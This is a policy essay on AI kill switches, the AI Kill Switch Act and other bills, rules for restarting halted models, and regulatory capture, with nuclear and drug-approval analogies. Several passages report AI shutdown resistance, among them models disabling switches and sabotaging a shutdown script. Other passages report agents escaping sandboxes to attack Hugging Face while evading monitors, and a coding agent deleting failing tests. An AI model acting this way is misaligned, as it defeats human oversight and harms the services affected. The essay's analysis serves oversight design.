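A large AI model can't be shut down with a single switch, because the developer may be training one version while others run on thousands of machines, some of which belong to other companies.

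| What has to stop | How to stop it | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A training run | Cancel the job on the developer's chips | Saved copies remain, and so do programs the model started elsewhere |
| Copies serving customers | Close the app and programming interface, then stop the servers | Staff may still have access through other routes |
| Internal agents | Revoke their passwords, cut their network access, then stop them | Nobody has a complete list of them |
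| Copies in partners' clouds | Use a contractual right, or have the partner stop them | The partner controls the machines and may be slow |
| Customers' systems | Warn customers and move them to an older model | Some systems fail, and others switch to a rival's model and carry on |
| Stolen or published weights | Ask websites and cloud companies to remove them | Anyone with a private copy can keep running it |

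Training is the easiest to stop, because the chips work together on one job that an engineer can cancel. Checkpoints, the copies of the unfinished model that the developer saves periodically, remain in storage. Reinforcement learning is harder to stop cleanly, because the model may practise by operating other computers, and cancelling the job doesn't end programs it has already started on them.

Revoking AI agents' passwords and cutting off the network before stopping the agents themselves could end most of the harm within seconds. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each acted once every 10 seconds, they would take another 126,000 actions during a 30-minute shutdown.

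Engineers also have to know where all the copies are. If a developer is running 20,000 copies and its list omits 1 percent of them, 200 will keep running after a shutdown based on that list. A developer can encrypt the weights and hold the keys, which prevents a partner from starting a new copy without the developer's consent, but a copy already in a machine's memory will run until someone stops it.

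A shutdown may be more dangerous for customers than the fault that prompted it. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages could lose the service during a night shift. Moving customers to an older model reduces this risk, unless the dangerous behaviour came from training data that both models share.

Partial shutdowns can be harder than complete ones. In June 2026 Anthropic had to cut off everyone from Claude Fable 5 because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer has much better options in an emergency only if it has already built controls that can remove a single function, customer or region.

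A model may also interfere with its own shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling a switch. Most of the known cases come from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. In 2025, for example, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to turn it off. These cases don't show how often a model would resist in ordinary use, but they are a good reason to put the shutdown controls on machines the model can't reach.

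A regulator could test a shutdown plan with a drill. The developer would stop a model on a night when few customers were using it, and inspectors would look for copies still responding to requests. They would also time each step and check whether customers' backup systems had started. A full drill would inconvenience customers, so the developer might test one region at a time and its partners' clouds separately.

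### Homeland Security's power to order a shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down (U.S. Congress, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could order a company to use these controls.

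The bill applies to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers the system to others (through a hosted service, for example), and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It sets no threshold for the number of computing operations. Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and yearly after that.

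The revenue test could exempt the newest models. A system released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a narrow reading no company would have to be able to shut it down until 2028 at the earliest. Homeland Security could read the test as covering revenue from all of a company's large models, or fix the problem when it revises the definitions. The bill also omits models that a company uses only internally and, unlike SB 1047, doesn't mention stopping a training run.

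Homeland Security could issue an order after deciding, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
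- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The fourth kind is very broad. A coding agent told to fix a program might delete the failing test instead. Read literally, the definition would count this as an unintended goal, and the company would have to report it within 15 days. Homeland Security's orders would have to be proportionate, so the department probably couldn't shut down a model for deleting a test, but it could receive thousands of such reports and miss an important one.

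The triggers are also too narrow in one respect, because the incident must already have happened. If researchers found a way to make a public model design a dangerous virus, but nobody had used the method yet, this probably wouldn't be a covered incident, so Homeland Security couldn't order the company to disable that ability. The FRONTIER Act's orders would be more useful here because they depend on an imminent risk.

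The Hugging Face attack might not have counted either. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company would rely on that phrase. A better exclusion would cover only what happens inside the test.

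The reporting deadline is also too long for an emergency. A company could report the three-day attack 12 days after it ended and still be on time, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed only 72 hours.

### Graded measures and review

Homeland Security could begin with less than a complete shutdown. The bill tells the department to consider requiring a graded set of controls, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability, suspending the system, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Because the department only has to consider these controls when writing the rules, a future Secretary could require just the four basic ones. That would be a mistake, because if a company could only switch everything off, officials would have to choose between a very disruptive order and no order.

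The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency, Homeland Security would get neither access to the company's servers nor its own kill switch. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check this through audits, inspections or the system's data. Investigators need the records, which an engineer in a hurry might otherwise erase along with the running copies of the model.

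A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider the order, which would stay in force during the review. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order, so a company might lose most of its customers before winning its case.

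Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger fine would be ruinous for a company at the bill's revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company earning $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, could pay it with a fifth of its revenue. Homeland Security could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which the richer company would find harder to ignore.

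One clause would weaken the requirement considerably, because the bill doesn't count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could find out during an emergency that its switch didn't work, repair it three weeks later, and face no penalty. An exception for defects found in a drill would make sense, but a company whose switch fails in an emergency should be penalized unless it had tested the switch properly.

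Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power fast enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. His first point fits the July attack, which had ended a week before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. An order would still help if an attack lasted longer or a company refused to act. His second point is less convincing for shutdowns, where companies have little reason to compete because customers rarely choose a model for how quickly its maker can turn it off.

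Supporters emphasise the requirement to have a switch more than the power to order its use. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers still haven't made clear who would use a switch, what it would turn off and what would justify using it. The Lieu-Moran bill names the official, but its answers to the other two questions need work.

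### Kennedy's emergency button

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. Kennedy argued that a model able to improve itself might escape human control.

Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to A News, Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools for checking prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. The New York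 Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy had called his bill imperfect but necessary.

Congress could meet Paul's objection by setting a cost or compute threshold, so that the developer of the underlying model would need the switch and the doctor would not. A more basic limit is that a company-held switch would help only if the company wanted to stop its model and otherwise couldn't. The company might not know its model was causing harm, or might know and prefer to keep selling it.

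| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs a switch | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Companies earning $500 million a year from a system that cost over $100 million in computing | Companies selling advanced models in the US |
| Who decides to use it | The developer, under conditions it writes itself | The developer, or Homeland Security after a covered incident | The developer |
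| Does it cover training? | Yes, explicitly | Not explicitly | Kennedy described a switch for the model itself |
| Who reviews the decision | A court, if the attorney general sues | Homeland Security, then a federal appeals court | Nobody, since there is no government order |
| Position in December 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In a House committee | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |

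None of the three bills would require a company to get approval before release. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to shared control, because the government could stop a model against the company's wishes. SB 1047 and Kennedy's bill would leave the decision with the company, although SB 1047 would have made the company state its conditions in advance and follow them.

### Where the federal bills stand

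In mid-September, senators saw no timetable for votes on Kennedy's bill or the other Senate AI bills, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though it had gained more sponsors, including Democrats Chris Pappas and Suhas Subramanyam.

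Lieu wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends in early January. That leaves very little time, because the bill hasn't left committee and would also need approval from the Senate and the president. He will be better placed in the next Congress, when Democrats will hold the House majority. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. If he reintroduces the Kill Switch Act in January, he could fix the revenue test and the exclusion for testing before the committee considers it.

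## Who approves a restart after a halt

The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security stop a model, but it sets no end date for the order, so officials and the company would have to work out during the emergency how the model could return. A restart needs its own rule because a mistake is more likely than at first release. The company is losing money, and its customers want the service back. The original test results are less reassuring because the model passed those tests and then went wrong. Engineers often have a repair before they understand the cause. The official who stopped the model may have acted on one alarming report without deciding what evidence would justify a restart. When the Commerce Department let Claude Fable 5 return in 2026, it had published no standard for doing so.

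### Two years at Davis-Besse

In 2001, cracks appeared at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, in the nozzles that carry control rods through the reactor's steel lid. That August, the NRC told operators of similar reactors to report on their nozzles. Its staff wanted the plants most at risk to inspect by the end of the year but let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running until February 16, 2002. The agency's inspector general later found that the staff had made that decision largely to spare the company expense.

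On March 6, workers found a cavity in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked from small cracks in one nozzle and eaten through the steel down to a thin stainless lining. The reactor was already off for refuelling, so the NRC didn't need to order a shutdown. According to the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), the agency sent the company a letter a week later recording six commitments the company had to meet before restarting. They included preserving the damaged parts as evidence, finding the cause, looking for the same corrosion elsewhere, and meeting with the NRC to ask for permission to restart.

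In April the NRC replaced its routine oversight of the plant with a special panel. The panel issued a restart checklist in August and revised it three times as inspectors learned more. The final version had about 30 items, and many had little to do with the lid. One concerned emergency pumps that debris might have damaged. Others covered the company's system for fixing known faults and the accuracy of what it told the NRC. The NRC's *Restart Action Matrix* (2004), the table of individual issues behind the checklist, ran to 47 pages.

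The panel's plan called for establishing root causes early, but nobody ever proved exactly how the corrosion had progressed. The NRC staff called the company's account "a plausible scenario". They accepted it because the company was replacing the corroded lid with an unused one from a cancelled plant in Michigan and had searched the rest of the cooling system for similar damage. The company also carried out seven assessments of why its staff and managers had missed the problem.

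The company asked for permission to restart in November 2003. It had already brought the cooling system to its normal pressure and temperature, without starting a nuclear reaction, to check the new lid for leaks. In December, inspectors found problems in how staff ran the plant, and a follow-up inspection found that the company had corrected them. The panel could only recommend a restart. James Caldwell, the head of the NRC's regional office, signed the approval on March 8, 2004, after nine other officials had agreed, including staff from enforcement and investigations. Under the NRC's later manual for such shutdowns, the commissioners or the agency's top staff official may also have to approve a restart if an earlier order is involved.

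The approval required yearly independent assessments for five years and another inspection of the cooling system midway through the next fuel cycle. The panel stayed in place, and inspectors watched the start-up continuously. A federal criminal investigation was still open when the NRC approved the restart. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had given the NRC false information before the discovery. The NRC was right to decide on safety without waiting for the criminal case, since a prosecution can take years. But it was relying on a company under investigation for misleading it, so it had also checked the accuracy of the company's records.

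Outsiders had less say in the restart. The panel held frequent public meetings, but a licensing board refused opponents a formal hearing. The commission upheld that refusal on August 17, 2004, five months after the restart approval, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group that took part in the appeal.

### Local consent in Japan

Japan's nuclear reactors shut down after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and each needed the regulator's approval under new safety standards to restart. By custom, operators also wait for the consent of the prefecture and the host towns, although no statute requires it. By December 2025 Japan had restarted 14 of its 33 operable reactors, according to Dawn's *Japan prepares to restart world's biggest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima*.

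The largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture, belongs to TEPCO, which also ran Fukushima. Two of its reactors passed the regulator's safety review in 2017. The regulator barred the plant from operating in 2021 because of management failures and lifted the ban in 2023, according to Canal 26's *El país asiático que reactiva su planta nuclear y pone en alerta* (2026). The governor of Niigata didn't consent until November 2025, and the prefecture's assembly backed him the following month. One reactor was running again by June 2026, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Associated Press, 2026).

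The governor's consent covered how residents would escape an accident, which the regulator's review left out. An earthquake in the nearby Noto region on January 1, 2024 had made that concern more pressing, so Niigata obtained commitments from the national government on seven matters before it agreed. In November 2026, 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026) reported that none of the 88 planned improvements to evacuation roads was complete and that work had begun on only 24 of about 50 shelters. The reactor had been running for months by then, and by consenting the governor had already given up his best means of pressing for the work.

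Local consent is also weak evidence that a plant is ready when it follows a payment unrelated to the reactor's safety. TEPCO pledged 100 billion yen (about $640 million) to the prefecture over ten years, and the national government promised to pay for the evacuation routes, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025*. Paying people who bear a risk can be fair, and the roads would make them safer, but the TEPCO money doesn't make the reactor safer. In a prefectural survey published that October, 60 percent of residents thought the conditions for a restart hadn't been met.

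### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for collecting it, according to its announcement, reprinted by VareseNews (2023). It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and didn't check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

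Under Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), issued on April 11, the halt order would stop applying once OpenAI had met seven conditions, due by April 30. They dealt mainly with notices to the public, the legal basis for using data, and the rights of users and non-users. OpenAI had until September to introduce proper age checks. The authority kept the power to intervene again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI's measures were inadequate.

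OpenAI restored the service 29 days after the order, on April 28. It had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, added a form for people who objected to this use, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. It also let people request the deletion of false statements about them, because it couldn't yet reliably correct such statements.

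These conditions were easy to verify because most of the changes were visible on the website. None of them altered the model, which OpenAI had already trained on the disputed data. The authority left the legality of that training to its investigation, which ended 18 months after the restart with Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The authority found several violations, including training without an adequate legal basis, and fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine while the case continued. ChatGPT had returned to Italy almost two years earlier, so the litigation did not delay the restart.

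### How OpenAI and Anthropic ended their own pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then considered each type of work separately. Some work resumed quickly under tighter controls, and OpenAI gave safety research priority in moving to new environments. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

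OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended before starting the largest run. It didn't say how much evidence would be enough. In a post quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if it "felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

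The August announcement described new controls, which OpenAI was still installing, to ensure that one compromised system could not by itself open a path to the internet. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI had therefore resumed some risky work before its containment was reliable, though that doesn't mean the August 28 restart caused the escape.

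The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they moved between systems, communicated across barriers meant to separate them, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That statement would still be true if agents could get out with some effort, or if the monitors noticed only after they had got out.

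Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart, and the public learned of it on October 23, three weeks after it happened. On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Under its November agreements with outside assessors, OpenAI still decides alone whether to stop or resume.

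Anthropic made similar decisions on a smaller scale. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. No American law required the company to get approval before resuming.

### What a restart rule has to settle

Each restart left something open.

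| Halt | Who had to agree besides the company | Time stopped | Still open at the restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davis-Besse | The NRC | Almost 25 months | The exact course of the corrosion; a criminal investigation |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | The national regulator and, by custom, the governor | About 14 years | Evacuation roads and shelters |
| ChatGPT in Italy | The data protection authority | 4 weeks | Whether the training had been lawful |
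| OpenAI's September pause | Nobody | 11 days | An outside check of the repairs |

An AI regulator would also have to leave some questions until after the restart, because a model that stayed offline for two years would be obsolete. The rule should separate the work a company must finish before the restart from the work it can finish afterwards. Each task in the second group should have a deadline, and the regulator should narrow the permission if the company misses it. Niigata's roads might be further along if the reactor had to stop whenever the roadwork fell behind schedule.

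A halt should end when the company has shown that the fault is gone, and clean tests alone are weak evidence of that. If agents had escaped once in 10,000 runs, the rule of three would require 30,000 runs without an escape to show, with 95% confidence, that a repair had lowered the rate. A better test is to recreate the escape on the old system, then repeat the same attack on the repaired one. If engineers can't recreate it, they can remove whatever made it possible, such as the agents' internet access, much as the Davis-Besse nuclear plant replaced its corroded reactor lid. If they can neither explain nor remove the cause, there is good reason to keep the model off.

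The people checking the repair should not include anyone who built it or who ordered the halt. Builders want to resume, while an official who ordered the halt may fear blame for lifting it too early or want to justify it. The NRC's division between a panel that recommends and an administrator who signs is worth copying, with the addition of technical staff who can attack the repaired system themselves. Organisations harmed by the incident should be able to comment and to see enough of the findings to protect their own systems, but they should not have a veto, because one angry company could then keep a rival's model offline.

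An emergency order could lapse after 14 days unless the regulator publishes a list of what must change. Italy's authority published its list in 12 days. Once the list is out, the halt should last until the company files evidence that it has made the changes, and the regulator should then have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to answer. The list may need to grow, as happened at Davis-Besse, but the regulator should add an item only if the new fault is serious enough to have justified a halt on its own, so that a halt over one fault doesn't become a review of the whole company.

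**Partial resumption.** OpenAI's method of restarting one kind of work at a time is sensible, provided someone outside the company checks the order. Tests in a sealed environment could come first, then safety research, then use by a small group of outsiders. If the regulator misses its deadline, the model could stay at the last stage it had been cleared for. The company would lose less from the delay, and the public wouldn't be given a model whose repair hadn't been examined.

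The company should be able to ask a court, within days, whether the evidence still supports the halt. People who fear the restart should be able to object before it happens. At Davis-Besse, the ruling on a hearing came when the reactor was already free to run. A written objection period of about a week would be too short to become a second veto.

The rule must also cover halts that the company starts itself. If every voluntary pause required official permission to end, companies would avoid pausing. If none did, a company could stop its model just before an order arrived and restart it whenever it liked. The best rule would let a developer resume freely after a precautionary pause, but require the regulator's agreement if the model had escaped or caused serious harm, whoever had switched it off. The NRC did this at Davis-Besse, where it set conditions on restarting a reactor that the company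 had already shut down for refuelling.

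## Capture of a single regulator and designs with several

A regulator that decides on releases, changes and restarts controls when some of the world's richest companies may sell their main product, so those companies have a strong reason to influence it, as do politicians who want something from them. A regulator is captured by industry when its decisions come to serve the firms it regulates, for example by approving their unsafe models or delaying a newcomer's. It is captured by politicians when its decisions come to serve the people above it, who may want to reward a friendly company or punish a critic. If the law requires only one regulator's consent, whoever controls that regulator controls every approval.

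### Stigler's theory

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. Governments can help companies by legally barring competitors, which companies can't do themselves. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such rules because each loses little and rarely gets to vote on a specific rule, while the few firms that benefit have a lot at stake.

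Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so he expected railroads to press hardest for low limits in states where rail journeys were short. He expected farmers to press for high limits in states where many of them owned trucks. The data fitted both predictions, even after he allowed for the quality of each state's roads. He mentioned the reverse case, in which the state singles out an industry and uses it for other ends, but he thought burdensome regulation was exceptional.

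George Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An assessment in ProMarket says that Stigler overclaimed. Sam Peltzman, who studied the 1962 drug law, defends a softer version of Stigler's argument. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), rules requiring proof of a drug's safety may, in Peltzman's view, do good on balance and still favour large firms, which can bear the cost more easily than small ones. Requiring approval for AI models would probably favour large firms too. If one application cost $5 million, it would take 0.5 percent of a $1 billion development budget and 10 percent of a $50 million one.

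### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture too casually. Carpenter also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*. Their definition requires the industry to push regulation away from the public interest knowingly and repeatedly. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

1. define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong;
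2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry set out to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of federal railroad regulation. Olney predicted that as the new commission got older, it would increasingly see things as the railroads did. The letter proves only that one railroad lawyer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that they had.

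Carpenter and Moss also call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulation. They add a type that Stigler neglected, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. One of their examples is the federal bank regulators who declared in the 1990s and 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

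The White House's decision to cut its AI review window from 90 days to 30 meets one part of the test for capture, since it moved policy towards what the industry wanted after the industry had raised concerns about the longer period. The charge of capture is plausible but unproven, because the change harmed the public only if 30 days is too short to test a model, and nobody has established that.

Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed can serve as a proxy for the public interest, so that capture means a departure from what Congress intended in a statute. This test would work for an AI licensing law but not for the release controls of 2026, because no statute defines their purpose.

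### How far AI companies influence their rules

Capture becomes more likely when technology changes fast, officials know less than the firms, and a few companies have most of the resources, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). All three conditions hold for frontier AI. Evidence that capture has already happened is harder to find.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The interviews are evidence of how companies influence policy, but they can't show how much any rule changed as a result. In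 *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues go further and call the companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources that each comment cited. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what would be expected if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material.

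This is good evidence against one form of capture, but companies can also influence officials through private meetings. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that business comments had disproportionate influence on final rules. An approval gate would also depend on a different document, the application, most of which only the developer can write.

Companies and officials also use accusations of capture to fight policies they oppose. When Dario Amodei called in June for a government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump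 Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, *Reverse regulatory capture*, describes the opposite tactic, in which companies try to defeat a rule they dislike by calling it capture.

Details of the proposed rule can help settle such disputes. Anthropic's framework has revenue and spending thresholds that would exempt most newcomers but not Anthropic itself, so it would be a poor way to shut out small rivals.

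### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission granted a construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the report. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the advisory committee in law, making its reports public and requiring hearings. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

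The commission was also slow to publish unwelcome research. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that a very severe accident might kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s produced much higher figures for larger reactors, and the commission didn't release it until 1973. In late 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach overheated fuel. Public hearings on the problem from January 1972 into 1973 revealed that some of the government's experts had serious doubts about the cooling systems. The division that developed new reactors also controlled much of the safety research.

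In October 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a separate agency that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy.

The Atomic Energy Commission regularly favoured the industry, but much of the bias came from the law. Congress had told the commission to make nuclear power succeed, and many of its scientists believed in that aim. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this is weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because the industry did not have to change the agency's purpose. Separating promotion from regulation was still sensible, although the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the promotional outlook had survived at the NRC.

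An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, where CAISI now sits, would have a similar conflict. Commerce exists largely to help American business, and its Secretary would be responsible for both AI exports and decisions to refuse approval for AI models.

### Offshore drilling before 2010

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and enforced drilling safety. It brought in more than $10 billion in a typical year. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history.

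The agency had exempted BP's well from a detailed environmental review. It had also approved a spill plan for the Gulf that listed walruses, which do not live there, among the local wildlife. One of its engineers testified that he had approved the drilling permit without the required evidence that the well's emergency valves could cut through the drill pipe. In May 2010 the department's inspector general reported that staff at a Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies, mostly some years earlier. One inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

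A newspaper columnist called the agency a "rubber stamp for BP", which Carpenter and Moss quote as a typical claim of capture. In their book, Christopher Carrigan argued that the agency's priorities largely followed those of Congress and successive presidents, who wanted oil and revenue. Both explanations may be partly right. Gifts and job offers could make an inspector lenient, but they don't explain why the agency's rules and budget favoured production for decades.

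The Interior Department then divided leasing, safety and revenue among three bodies. A similar revenue problem could arise with AI. Trump has favoured government stakes in AI companies, following the 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. If the government owned part of a developer, it would lose money by refusing that developer's model and might make money by refusing a competitor's.

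### Industry fees and drug approvals

Companies' fees pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, so critics fear that the agency has come to see drug makers as customers. The 1992 law that introduced the fees also brought review deadlines, so the effect of the fees is hard to separate from that of the deadlines.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of patients' lives, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for other drugs, although the plausible range was 1.3 to 28 and FDA staff disputed the data. Mary Olson found more reports of serious side effects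 for drugs that were reviewed faster.

These studies give more reason to worry about rushed decisions than about fees themselves. A fee that doesn't depend on the verdict gives an agency no direct reason to approve. But the FDA negotiates the terms of its fees with the industry every five years, and companies can press for faster reviews in exchange for the money. An AI law could set the fee by a formula and leave review times to the legislature.

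### Presidents who favour or punish

On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company tried to bar its use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes the ban and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which preceded the June export controls on the company's models.

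The Center for American Progress fears that a White House that chooses early users could give one party's national committee access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's because the president's family had invested in that competitor. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls a place among the trusted partners one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, so officials can reward companies as well as punish them.

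*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adds that a powerful regulator could demand secret access to models, or use safety reports to monitor what companies can do. It also warns that a hostile government could inherit a reporting system that companies had built voluntarily, and would not have to change its structure.

The White House also has a reasonable case. The June directive followed a specific report from Amazon's researchers, and Commerce lifted it after 18 days. Two weeks after the directive, officials asked OpenAI to limit its release too, which doesn't fit a campaign against Anthropic alone. An elected president also has a better claim than a company to decide how much danger the country should accept. Carpenter and Moss insist that a motive is not proof, and that applies to politicians as well as firms.

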